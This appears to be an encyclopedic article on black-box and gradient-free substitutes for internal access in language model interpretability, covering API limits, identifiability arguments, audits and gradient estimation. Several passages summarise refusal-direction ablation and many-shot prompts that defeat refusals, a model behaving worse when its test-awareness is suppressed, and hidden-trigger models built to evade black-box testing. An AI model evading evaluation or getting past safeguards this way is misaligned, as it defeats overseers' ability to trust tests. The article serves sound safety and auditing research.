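# Black-box and gradient-free substitutes for internal access in language model interpretability

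## What interpretability methods need and what public interfaces provide

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its outputs. For large language models, most methods involve recording the numbers inside the model, altering them, or computing how the output would respond to small changes in them. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this on an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. Developers of closed models keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns an answer.

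Many of the most capable models are closed, so outsiders have the least access to the models that most need explaining. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes a divided field in which companies study their own models in private, while academic groups study small open models and hope that the findings carry over. Researchers without internal access also rely on substitutes, which are procedures that use weaker access to estimate what a stronger method would have measured, or to do the same job in another way. For example, researchers can delete a word from a prompt and watch how the answer changes instead of computing a gradient, or give the model a written instruction to be cautious instead of altering its internal state. To judge whether a substitute works on a target model (the model one wants to understand), it helps to know what the missing access would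 have supplied.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the prompt, the model looks up an embedding, which in large models is a vector of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, which makes the state after layer $l$ a running sum:

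$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding, and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the updates from attention and the MLP at layer $k$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token.

After the last layer the model rescales the final state to a standard size, giving a vector $z$. It then takes the dot product of $z$ with a separate vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a raw score for how well the token fits as the next one. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

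$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_t)}{\sum_i \exp(z \cdot u_i)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their log-probabilities (using natural logarithms) would be about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The softmax has shifted all three logits down by the same 2.41, so the gap between "Yes" and "No" is still exactly 1. That gap is the log-odds of the two tokens, and Chlenski and colleagues can therefore treat it as a direct reading of $z$ along the direction $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$.

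In the last step, sampling, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Two settings commonly adjust the draw. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "Yes" in the example from 0.67 to 0.87. Top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability.

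Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher with internal access can separate it into its terms. The logit lens applies the final rescaling and the vectors $u_t$ to an intermediate state $h^{(l)}$, which gives the model's prediction at layer $l$. Direct logit attribution does the same calculation for each $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ separately, which gives each term's contribution to the final log-odds. Neither method works from the model's final output alone, because the output reflects only the total.

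### The access primitives

An access primitive is a basic operation that an interface allows on a model. Seven of them cover most interpretability work.

Training a probe requires only the ability to read activations. A researcher might run the model on a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, save the activation at a middle layer for each, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two sets apart. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information that separates true from false, whether or not the model's answers reveal it. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires the same access but far more data. An SAE is a second network that learns to represent each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that stands for a concept.

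Other methods also change activations. To make a steering vector, researchers commonly average the activations on prompts that show some behavior and subtract the average on prompts that do not. Adding a multiple of that vector to the residual stream in a new run pushes the output toward the behavior. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and these interventions are one way to test whether the model uses it.

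A gradient gives the output's rate of change with respect to each number in the input. One form of gradient attribution uses this to score each token of the prompt. The researcher picks an output quantity, such as the log-odds of "Yes" over "No", and computes its gradient with respect to each token's embedding. The token's score is the dot product of that gradient and the embedding. This method is attractive because it needs only one forward pass and one backward pass to score every token, however many there are.

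The weights are the model's learned parameters. Anyone who has them can run the model locally and so has every other primitive too. Access to another primitive does not imply access to the weights, since a provider could return activations from its own servers without releasing them. Circuit analysis, which traces a behavior to particular components and the connections between them, usually starts with access to the weights.

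Log-probabilities are outputs, but they contain more information than the generated text. A researcher can use them to compute leave-one-out attributions by removing one sentence from the prompt, running the model again, and recording how much the log-odds change.

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with special markers where the instructions, the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Someone running an open model controls this format and can write any part of the sequence, including the first words of the model's answer, a technique auditors call prefilling.

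What remains is text alone, which supports behavioral tests. The researcher asks a question in many forms and counts the answers.

Papers usually sort these operations into levels, from black-box access (inputs and outputs only) to white-box access (the model's internals), but they define the levels differently. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), which tries to infer the subject of a model's fine-tuning data from the fine-tuned model itself, counts next-token probabilities as black-box and tests a text-only variant separately. Its middle level, gray-box, allows the activations of every layer but no parameters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies activations as white-box, along with logits, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom training objective. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box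 Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, white-box access also includes the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. A method said to need "only black-box access" may therefore still need log-probabilities, in which case it can't be run on the many commercial models that don't provide them.

### What a commercial interface offers in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a developer reference page that uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example model, illustrates what an ordinary commercial interface offers. The interface accepts text, images or files and returns text or structured data. Developers can set a temperature between 0 and 2 and a top-p cutoff, limit the output length, and request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. They can also supply a schema or grammar that the output must follow, which helps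 researchers who need only a "Yes" or "No". No setting returns an activation or a gradient, and none accepts a vector to add to the residual stream. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advertises "mid-turn steering", but this means sending the model more written instructions while it works.

Callers have partial control of the chat format. OpenAI lets them label messages as system, developer, user or assistant, and system and developer messages take precedence over user messages. Callers can include earlier assistant replies in the input, but they cannot write the sequence token by token, as someone with the weights can.

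Several of these settings are unavailable on the strongest models. Most leading models now produce reasoning text before the answer, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the loss of these settings among the changes developers had to plan for when Astra came out in September. Reasoning is also always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, where developers should leave out the sampling settings and a request that prefills the answer returns an error.

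Callers mostly cannot read the full reasoning text. OpenAI provides a summary and returns the full version only in encrypted form, for the caller to send back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an empty reasoning field by default and a readable summary on request. Methods that rely on text alone therefore cannot use all the text the model generates.

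This affects measurement too. Write $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The probability of an answer is then an average over everything the model might have written first:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Each call returns an answer that follows one random draw of $r$. Deleting a word from the prompt changes which reasoning is likely, but comparing one answer from before the deletion with one from after mixes the effect of the deletion with random variation between draws. Repeated calls average out this variation, but slowly. The estimate of a probability $p$ from $n$ independent calls has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 2.5 percentage points when $p = 0.5$ and $n = 400$. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would probably not appear in those 400 calls. If the model instead answered directly with a single token, one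 request for log-probabilities could reveal that answer, provided it ranked among the 20 tokens that the interface returns.

### Why providers withhold the rest

Researchers who argue for wider access name security as the main obstacle. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse-engineer, and cites earlier work on recovering internal parameters, embedding layers and even weights. Gradients are sensitive because they depend on the model's weights. If a model computed only $f(x) = w \cdot x$, its gradient with respect to the input would be $w$, and one query would reveal the whole model. A transformer is far more complex, but an attacker can collect many gradients from it. Companies that sell access to a model have an interest in preventing others from rebuilding it.

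That is a good reason not to give every customer gradients, but a weaker reason to refuse a vetted evaluator, because the same paper describes ways to lower the risk. The evaluator can query internals through an API that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises. Some customers already have limited control over weights they never see. The paper gives the example of GPT-4o, which users could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service. But these arrangements, like any access beyond inputs and outputs, require the cooperation of whoever holds the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or an incident-response team that arrives after something has gone wrong.

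### The usual substitutes

Every substitute has its own requirements, and some exceed what a public API provides. The clearest case is the finite difference, which estimates a derivative by changing a number slightly, running the model again and dividing the change in output by the size of the step. This avoids the backward pass, but the tokens in a prompt can't be changed slightly, so the researcher still needs a way to alter embeddings, activations or weights. Studying a surrogate model, an open model used in place of the closed target, restores every primitive, but for a different model.

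| Withheld primitive | A method that needs it | Usual substitute | What the substitute still requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Probe, sparse autoencoder | Log-odds between chosen answers, or features inferred from behavior | Log-probabilities that include both answers, or many prompts and a reliable way to score the replies |
| Changing activations | Steering vector, activation patching | Instructions or examples in the prompt | Control of the system or user message, and a model that follows it |
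| Gradients | Gradient attribution | Leave-one-out deletion | One extra run per deleted part, and log-probabilities or repeated samples to measure the change |
| Gradients | Gradient attribution | Finite differences | Forward runs with small numerical changes to embeddings, activations or weights |
| Weights | Circuit analysis | The same analysis on an open surrogate model | The surrogate's weights, and evidence from the target's outputs that the two models agree |
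| Log-probabilities | Log-odds, leave-one-out scores | Answer frequencies over repeated samples | Many calls under identical settings, and answers that are not too rare |
| Control of the chat format | Prefilling the model's answer | Instructions in the system prompt | A model that follows the instruction |

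## What it means for a substitute to work

A substitute for internal access can work in three senses. It can estimate the same quantity as the method it replaces, measure something else that leads to the same conclusion, or only serve the same practical purpose. A substitute that works in the third sense can fail in the other two. For example, a researcher can score a word in a prompt by deleting it or by computing a gradient, and the two scores can differ. Whether the difference matters depends on what the score is for.

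### Same quantity, same conclusion, same purpose

A finite difference estimates the gradient. For a smooth function, the error shrinks as the step gets smaller, until rounding error dominates, so a researcher can say how far off the estimate is likely to be.

Deletion scores measure something different from gradient scores. Suppose that the gradient method gives three words in a prompt the scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and that deleting each word in turn lowers the log-odds by 3.1, 0.4 and 0.3. No single rescaling turns one list into the other. Both lists put the same word first, so a researcher can use either to find which word mattered most, but the deletion scores don't measure how quickly the output responds to a small change in the embedding.

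Under the loosest standard, a substitute needs only to produce the wanted result, whatever it measures. For example, a developer who wants more cautious answers can add a steering vector or write an instruction, and judge both by how cautious the answers are.

Prompting can meet that standard while failing to reproduce what steering does inside the model. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) removed the direction associated with refusal from the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which then answered harmful requests it would normally refuse. They also tried to get this behavior from text alone, by placing up to 64 harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, the prompts got past the model's refusals. But the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as the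 researchers added more. If the examples worked as steering does, they should have brought the activations closer.

Mishra and colleagues also prove that almost surely no prompt reproduces the steered activations exactly. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and adding a steering vector almost always gives a point outside that set. An exact match is a strict test, and the proof does not show whether some prompt comes close. The experiments are more informative about that, though they cover only small models and a few ways to construct a prompt.

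None of this matters to a developer who only wants the behavior. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept, and prompting beat every steering method tested. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought steering with sparse autoencoders close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference by selecting and labelling the features better, so the size of prompting's lead depends partly on how well the competing method is set up.

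### Identical behavior, different internals

If the quantity a researcher wants is internal, there is a general argument that no black-box substitute can be sure of recovering it. It has three premises:

1. The result of a black-box method depends only on the model's outputs. If two models give the same outputs with the same probabilities on every input, the method cannot tell them apart.
2. Two models can behave identically on every input and still compute their outputs differently.
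3. Some claims about internals are true of one such model and false of the other.

Therefore, no black-box method can establish those claims, however many queries it uses, unless the researcher assumes something about the kind of model being queried.

The first premise is close to a definition. For the other two, take the function XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Write $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, an operation known as ReLU. Two networks, each with two hidden units, compute XOR as follows:

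$$A(x,y) = [x+y]_+ - 2\,[x+y-1]_+ \qquad\qquad B(x,y) = [x-y]_+ + [y-x]_+$$

| $x$ | $y$ | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts the ones in its input and subtracts 2 when there are two. Network B detects whether the inputs differ. The claim "some hidden unit is active when both inputs are 1" is true of A and false of B, but no binary query can distinguish the networks because their outputs are the same. Forcing the second hidden unit to zero on the input (1, 1) does distinguish them, since it changes A's output from 0 to 2 and leaves B's at 0.

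The same thing happens in networks with feedback. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with identical input-output statistics at a fixed response delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the two apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin like this.

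The second premise faces a serious objection, because the two XOR networks agree only on binary inputs. At $x = y = 0.5$, A returns 1 and B returns 0, so a user who could submit fractions could tell them apart with one query. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide has a region of parameter settings that the network's function determines, apart from reordering the units and rescaling their weights. Behavior therefore does sometimes determine the internals, but the theorem assumes a known architecture and real-valued inputs, while users of a commercial API send discrete tokens to a model whose architecture the company may not disclose. The paper also constructs networks that have no removable units but whose weights can still vary without changing the function.

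The third premise also has limits, because it covers only claims on which behaviorally identical models can differ. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical output scores on all inputs, their final-layer representations match up to an invertible change of coordinates and a shift. (The proof assumes that the representations have the same dimension and that neither the representations nor the output vectors leave any direction unused.) Behavior therefore constrains the final layer considerably, but it constrains the earlier computation much less.

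Models trained in the same way may not compute in the same way. He et al. examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. On a task that requires working out which of two named people receives an object, all ten were 91% to 99% accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention sublayer) that carried the answer on more than 90% of prompts. This set had one head in two of the runs, two heads in four and three heads in another three. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five. The runs can't be treated as behaviorally identical, since models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. But the results do show that knowing a model's training recipe and score isn't enough to know its circuit.

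### Two reasons for the same refusal

Two models can get the same score on a safety test even if only one has learned what the developer wanted. Suppose the test has 500 harmful requests, all taken from published safety tests, and 500 harmless ones. One model refuses a request when it represents the request as harmful, and the other refuses when the wording resembles a published safety test. Both models refuse all the harmful requests and answer all the harmless ones.

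The example as described shows a problem with the test set. A harmful request in an ordinary user's words would make the two models respond differently, and a tester who thought of it could find the difference through the API. The example illustrates the general argument only if the two internal signals coincide on every possible prompt, so that no query could distinguish the models. Even then, the difference might matter to the developer, because later fine-tuning could change one mechanism and leave the other intact.

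Some evidence supports the worry about tests. Mishra and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but behaved worse when researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being tested. In one trial, the rate of misaligned behavior reached 8%. Steering can have side effects, so this is weaker evidence than an unsafe response to an ordinary prompt.

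With internal access, researchers can at least test what a refusal depends on. He and colleagues removed a single direction from the residual stream of five instruction-tuned models, and refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. This shows that refusal depends on the direction, but not whether the direction represents harm, resemblance to a test, or something else that the two have in common.

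### The limit of finite queries

Most failures that worry auditors do show up in behavior, on some input. The difficulty is finding the input. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when 20 independent yes-or-no properties of the prompt all take particular values, and that each value is equally likely in the test prompts. A random prompt then meets the condition with probability

$$\varepsilon = 2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

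which is about the chance of guessing a six-digit code. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, sets out the consequences. The expected number of random queries before the first hit is $1/\varepsilon$, or about a million. To find the condition with probability $1-\eta$, a tester needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ queries, which comes to 3.1 million for a 95% chance.

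By the same formula, a tester who sees no failure in 10,000 random prompts can be 95% confident that the condition arises less than about once in 3,300 such prompts. This bound is useful if the test prompts resemble real use. Srivastava's example of a mismatch is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then sold to someone who drives in snow every day.

More queries or better guesses reduce this problem, unlike the problem of identical behavior. For example, a tester who suspects that a model misbehaves after a certain date can put that date in the prompt. But no strategy helps in every case. Srivastava constructs a family of models in which a hash function scatters the triggering inputs, so each new query has the same chance of success whatever the tester has learned from earlier ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer can also build a model that someone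 with a secret key can trigger every time, but that no efficient tester without the key can distinguish from a safe one.

Reading activations does not automatically avoid this difficulty. If the internal warning sign appears only when the condition holds, a probe will find it as rarely as the tester finds the behavior. Srivastava proves that an evaluator with a good enough probe can estimate the risk in deployment without depending on $\varepsilon$, but the theorem assumes the evaluator also has a sample of deployment inputs. The benefit comes from that sample, since anyone who has it could run the model on it and average the losses without a probe. To estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the theorem's bound requires about 49,000 deployment samples if the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, while a standard bound for the plain average requires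 about 740.

### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than black-box access. Much of the case rests on the fact that a finite set of queries can reveal a failure but can't, without further assumptions, guarantee that none exists. Auditors choose their queries by guesswork, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a separate filter around it. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor remedy, because the reasons it gives may not match the process that produced the answer.

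Internal access gives an auditor more ways to search for failures. The auditor can use gradients to construct prompts that break the model's safeguards, fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, or alter its activations directly. Altering activations may expose a failure without the prompt that would normally cause it. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on open models, which researchers then transferred to the closed ones.

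Casper and colleagues' sycophancy example is less convincing. In it, an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. They argue that if a classifier trained on the model's activations could not tell whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence of even treatment than any number of sample answers. This is true if the classifier is good enough to find the information when it is there. But a capable model probably represents what the user has said about themselves, so the classifier would succeed, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses the information.

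Many audits concern only behavior, so two tools with identical outputs should get identical results even if their internals differ. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor compares selection rates across sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8 however the tool works inside. Cen and Alur (2024) use this law as their case study in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* and argue that an audit's purpose should determine the level of access. They consider black-box access the minimum, partly because it provides evidence about the actual system, whereas the same training data or architecture can produce many different models. This is a good reason to test the model as well as review its paperwork, but not to prefer queries to weights, since an auditor with the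 weights can run the queries too. Their points about cost and standardization are stronger, because one behavioral test can serve many systems. They also accept that such tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which are sometimes legally relevant.

Even when a question is about a model's internals, access helps only as much as the methods that use it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) prove that an internal tool can improve predictions of a model's behavior only to the extent that its output adds information beyond what the auditor already has from queries and explanations. Internal evidence can also be ambiguous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on functions such as XOR, enumerated the candidate explanations, and found that several incompatible ones passed the field's usual tests perfectly. Researchers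 also disagree about networks they can inspect in full. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) learn qualitatively different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that two of these, Clock and Pizza, are the same algorithm.

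Internal methods also need enough data. Researchers often estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and draw a conclusion directly from the estimate. When He and colleagues applied this practice to claims that missed the required success rate by half a percentage point, batches of 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time, and batches of 2,000 did so 16% of the time.

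## Finite differences in place of gradients

Of the usual substitutes, the finite difference stays closest to the method it replaces, because it estimates the gradient itself. Let $f$ be the output of interest, such as the log-odds of "Yes" over "No", and let $x_j$ be the embedding of token $j$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_j$ is

$$\nabla_{x_j} f = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{j,1}},\ \dots,\ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{j,d}}\right)$$

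The derivative is with respect to the embedding because the lookup from token to embedding is not differentiable. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, therefore starts from the embeddings and combines the $d$ values for each token into one score, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*.

### Estimating a gradient from forward passes

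Write $h$ for the step and $e$ for the vector that is 1 at the number to change and 0 elsewhere. The one-sided and central differences are

$$\frac{f(x+he)-f(x)}{h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{f(x+he)-f(x-he)}{2h}$$

For small $h$, the one-sided estimate is off by about $h f''/2$ and the central one by about $h^2 f'''/6$, where $f''$ and $f'''$ are the second and third derivatives along $e$. So halving the step halves the one-sided error and quarters the central error.

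Finite differences are slow because they need so many forward passes. A prompt of 100 tokens with embeddings of width 4,096 has 409,600 input values, so central differences need 819,200 forward passes. At 20 passes a second, that would take more than 11 hours. Backpropagation gives the same gradient from one forward pass and one backward pass.

Changing all the numbers at once looks like a way out. Draw a vector $u$ of independent standard normal values and compute

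$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+hu)-f(x-hu)}{2h}\,u$$

For small $h$, the average of $\hat g$ over many draws is the gradient, but a single draw is very noisy. With $D$ inputs, the average over $n$ draws has an expected squared error of $(D+1)/n$ times the squared length of the gradient. If a researcher used the same 819,200 passes on random directions, the typical error would be as large as the gradient.

Attribution needs much less than the full gradient, though. The token score $x_j \cdot \nabla_{x_j} f$ is the slope of $f$ in the direction of the embedding. Two forward passes are enough to estimate it, one with the embedding multiplied by $1+h$ and one with it multiplied by $1-h$. Scoring all 100 tokens takes 200 forward passes, which is more computation than one backward pass but still practical.

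### Choosing the step size

Rounding limits how small the step $h$ can be, because dividing by a small $h$ magnifies any error in the outputs. If rounding can put each output off by $\varepsilon$, the central difference can be off by $\varepsilon/h$ from rounding alone.

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns log-odds into a probability, makes a convenient test case. Its slope at $x=1$ is 0.1966. Suppose an interface returns $\sigma$ to four decimal places:

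| Step $h$ | Output at $1+h$ | Output at $1-h$ | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.7311 | 0.7311 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7311 | 0.7310 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.7503 | 0.7109 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.9975 | 0.0180 | 0.098 |

With the two smallest steps, the estimate is mostly rounding error. With the largest step, the two points lie on opposite flat ends of the curve, and the line between them is half as steep as the curve at $x=1$. Minimizing the sum of the two errors, $h^2|f'''|/6 + \varepsilon/h$, gives a best step of $(3\varepsilon/|f'''|)^{1/3}$, or about 0.16 here. Researchers don't know $f'''$ in advance for a language model, so they try several steps and look for a range over which the estimate barely changes.

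Random noise causes larger errors than rounding. If the interface returned only sampled answers and the researcher estimated each probability from 400 calls, the slope estimate at $h=0.1$ would have a standard error of about 0.16, nearly as large as the slope. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100,000 calls on each side. Returned log-probabilities can also vary between identical calls, which similarly limits how small a step is useful.

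### When the exact gradient misleads

Even a perfect estimate of the gradient can be a poor attribution. At $x=6$, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.0025, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score of 0.015. But moving from $x=0$ to $x=6$ raises the output from 0.50 to nearly 1, a change of about 0.50. The score is too small by a factor of more than 30 because the sigmoid is nearly flat at $x=6$, a condition known as saturation.

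Integrated gradients, a white-box method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. For the sigmoid with a baseline of 0, the integral recovers the full 0.4975. Software approximates the integral with gradients at a few points. Three gradients at $x = 1, 3, 5$ give 0.497, while those at $x = 2, 4, 6$ give only 0.250. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which applies the method to the components behind refusal, uses midpoints, like the first set, because their error shrinks as the inverse square of the number of steps.

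Choosing a baseline for text is harder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token, which its model learned during training to treat as missing information. Ordinary left-to-right language models have no equivalent. They never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information, so the path from such a baseline to the actual input passes through inputs unlike anything in training.

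The correction can still matter a lot. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding the attention heads and MLPs behind a behavior, using a score that rises as the selected components preserve more of the model's performance. With the same number of backward passes, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20 on four arithmetic tasks, while the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.14 on each. The two methods scored almost the same on subject–verb agreement.

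### GEEX: integrated gradients from queries alone

Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, combine integrated gradients with random-direction estimates. Their method, GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), needs only the model's outputs on inputs of the researcher's choosing. It works as follows:

1. Choose a search distribution, which determines where to query the model. Cai and Wunder use a Gaussian centered on the input, so each query is $x+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $s$.
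2. Estimate the gradient by weighting each noise vector by the output it produced:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x+\epsilon_k)\,\frac{\epsilon_k}{s^2}$$

3. Spread the queries along the path from a baseline $x'$. Each query gets its own random position $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1, and the final scores are

$$\xi = (x-x')\circ\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x'+\alpha_k(x-x')+\epsilon_k\big)\,\frac{\epsilon_k}{s^2}$$

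where $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. GEEX also pairs each noise vector with its negative. This turns the estimate in step 2 into the random-direction central difference given earlier, with $s$ as the step size.

Cai and Wunder argue that, with enough queries, the scores satisfy four axioms. Sensitivity means that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Insensitivity means that a feature gets a score of zero if the function does not depend on it. Implementation invariance means that models computing the same function get identical scores, which is automatically true of any black-box method. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. Cai and Wunder also claim completeness, meaning the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

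The completeness claim is too strong when the noise has a fixed size. The proof treats the higher-order terms as averaging to zero, but they need not. For $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=0$, the true gradient is 0, but the estimate converges to $3s^2$. With $s=1$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the GEEX score converges to 4, although the output changes by only 1. The estimator converges to the average gradient around a point. SmoothGrad, a white-box method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, computes the same quantity. The proof of sensitivity relies on completeness, so it has the same gap. Smaller noise reduces the bias but magnifies output errors, as described above.

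Cai and Wunder tested GEEX on image classifiers with 5,000 queries per explanation. They deleted pixels in order of their scores, replacing each with its baseline value, and recorded the average proportional fall in the classifier's confidence. Higher is better:

| Images | Inputs per image | Integrated gradients | GEEX | SmoothGrad | Gradient estimate without a path | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
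| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 268,203 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.400 |

GEEX also beat the black-box methods LIME and RISE on all three datasets. On photographs, SmoothGrad and the estimate without a path did worse than deleting pixels at random, which Cai and Wunder attribute to saturation.

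GEEX matched integrated gradients on the small images, where 5,000 queries is generous because central differences would need only 1,568 to estimate the gradient at one point. On photographs, the number of queries was a small fraction of the number of inputs, and GEEX scored worse than integrated gradients, though the gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. The photographs are the better guide to language models, since a 100-token prompt has even more gradient entries to estimate. On photographs, GEEX could also blur the noise so that neighboring pixels changed together, a shortcut that embeddings don't obviously allow.

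The successor method, *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025), avoids the problem by estimating gradients in a proxy space instead of with respect to the input, so it works on any type of input, including text. Its scores are unbiased estimates of Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

### Where small changes are possible

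Researchers can't compute finite differences with respect to embeddings through an interface that accepts only text, however many queries they make, because they can't change a token slightly. If an API also accepts images, they could shift pixel values slightly and compare the log-probabilities it returns, but this would measure the influence of the image, not the words.

Anyone with the weights can alter the embeddings, but can usually run a backward pass too. Finite differences are therefore useful mainly to researchers who can alter embeddings or activations but can't easily compute gradients. They might be using software that only runs models forward, lack the extra memory a backward pass needs, or depend on a provider that accepts edited activations but doesn't return gradients.

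*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt token's influence on the predicted next token from forward passes alone, given access to the embeddings. It adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and searches for the largest amount that leaves the prediction unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these amounts across the prompt, adds noise of that size to each token's embedding in turn, and scores the token by how far the probability of the original prediction falls. With ten search steps per token and ten noise vectors per step, a 100-token prompt would need roughly 10,000 forward passes.

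Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested six open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using a faithfulness score that gives random attributions zero. On factual completions, Noiser averaged 1.81, against 0.59 for the gradient multiplied by the embedding and 0.48 for integrated gradients from a zero baseline. It also had the highest averages on the other two datasets. The size of the noise mattered, as it does for any finite difference. Noiser averaged only 1.09 with unscaled noise and 1.21 with a randomly chosen scale.

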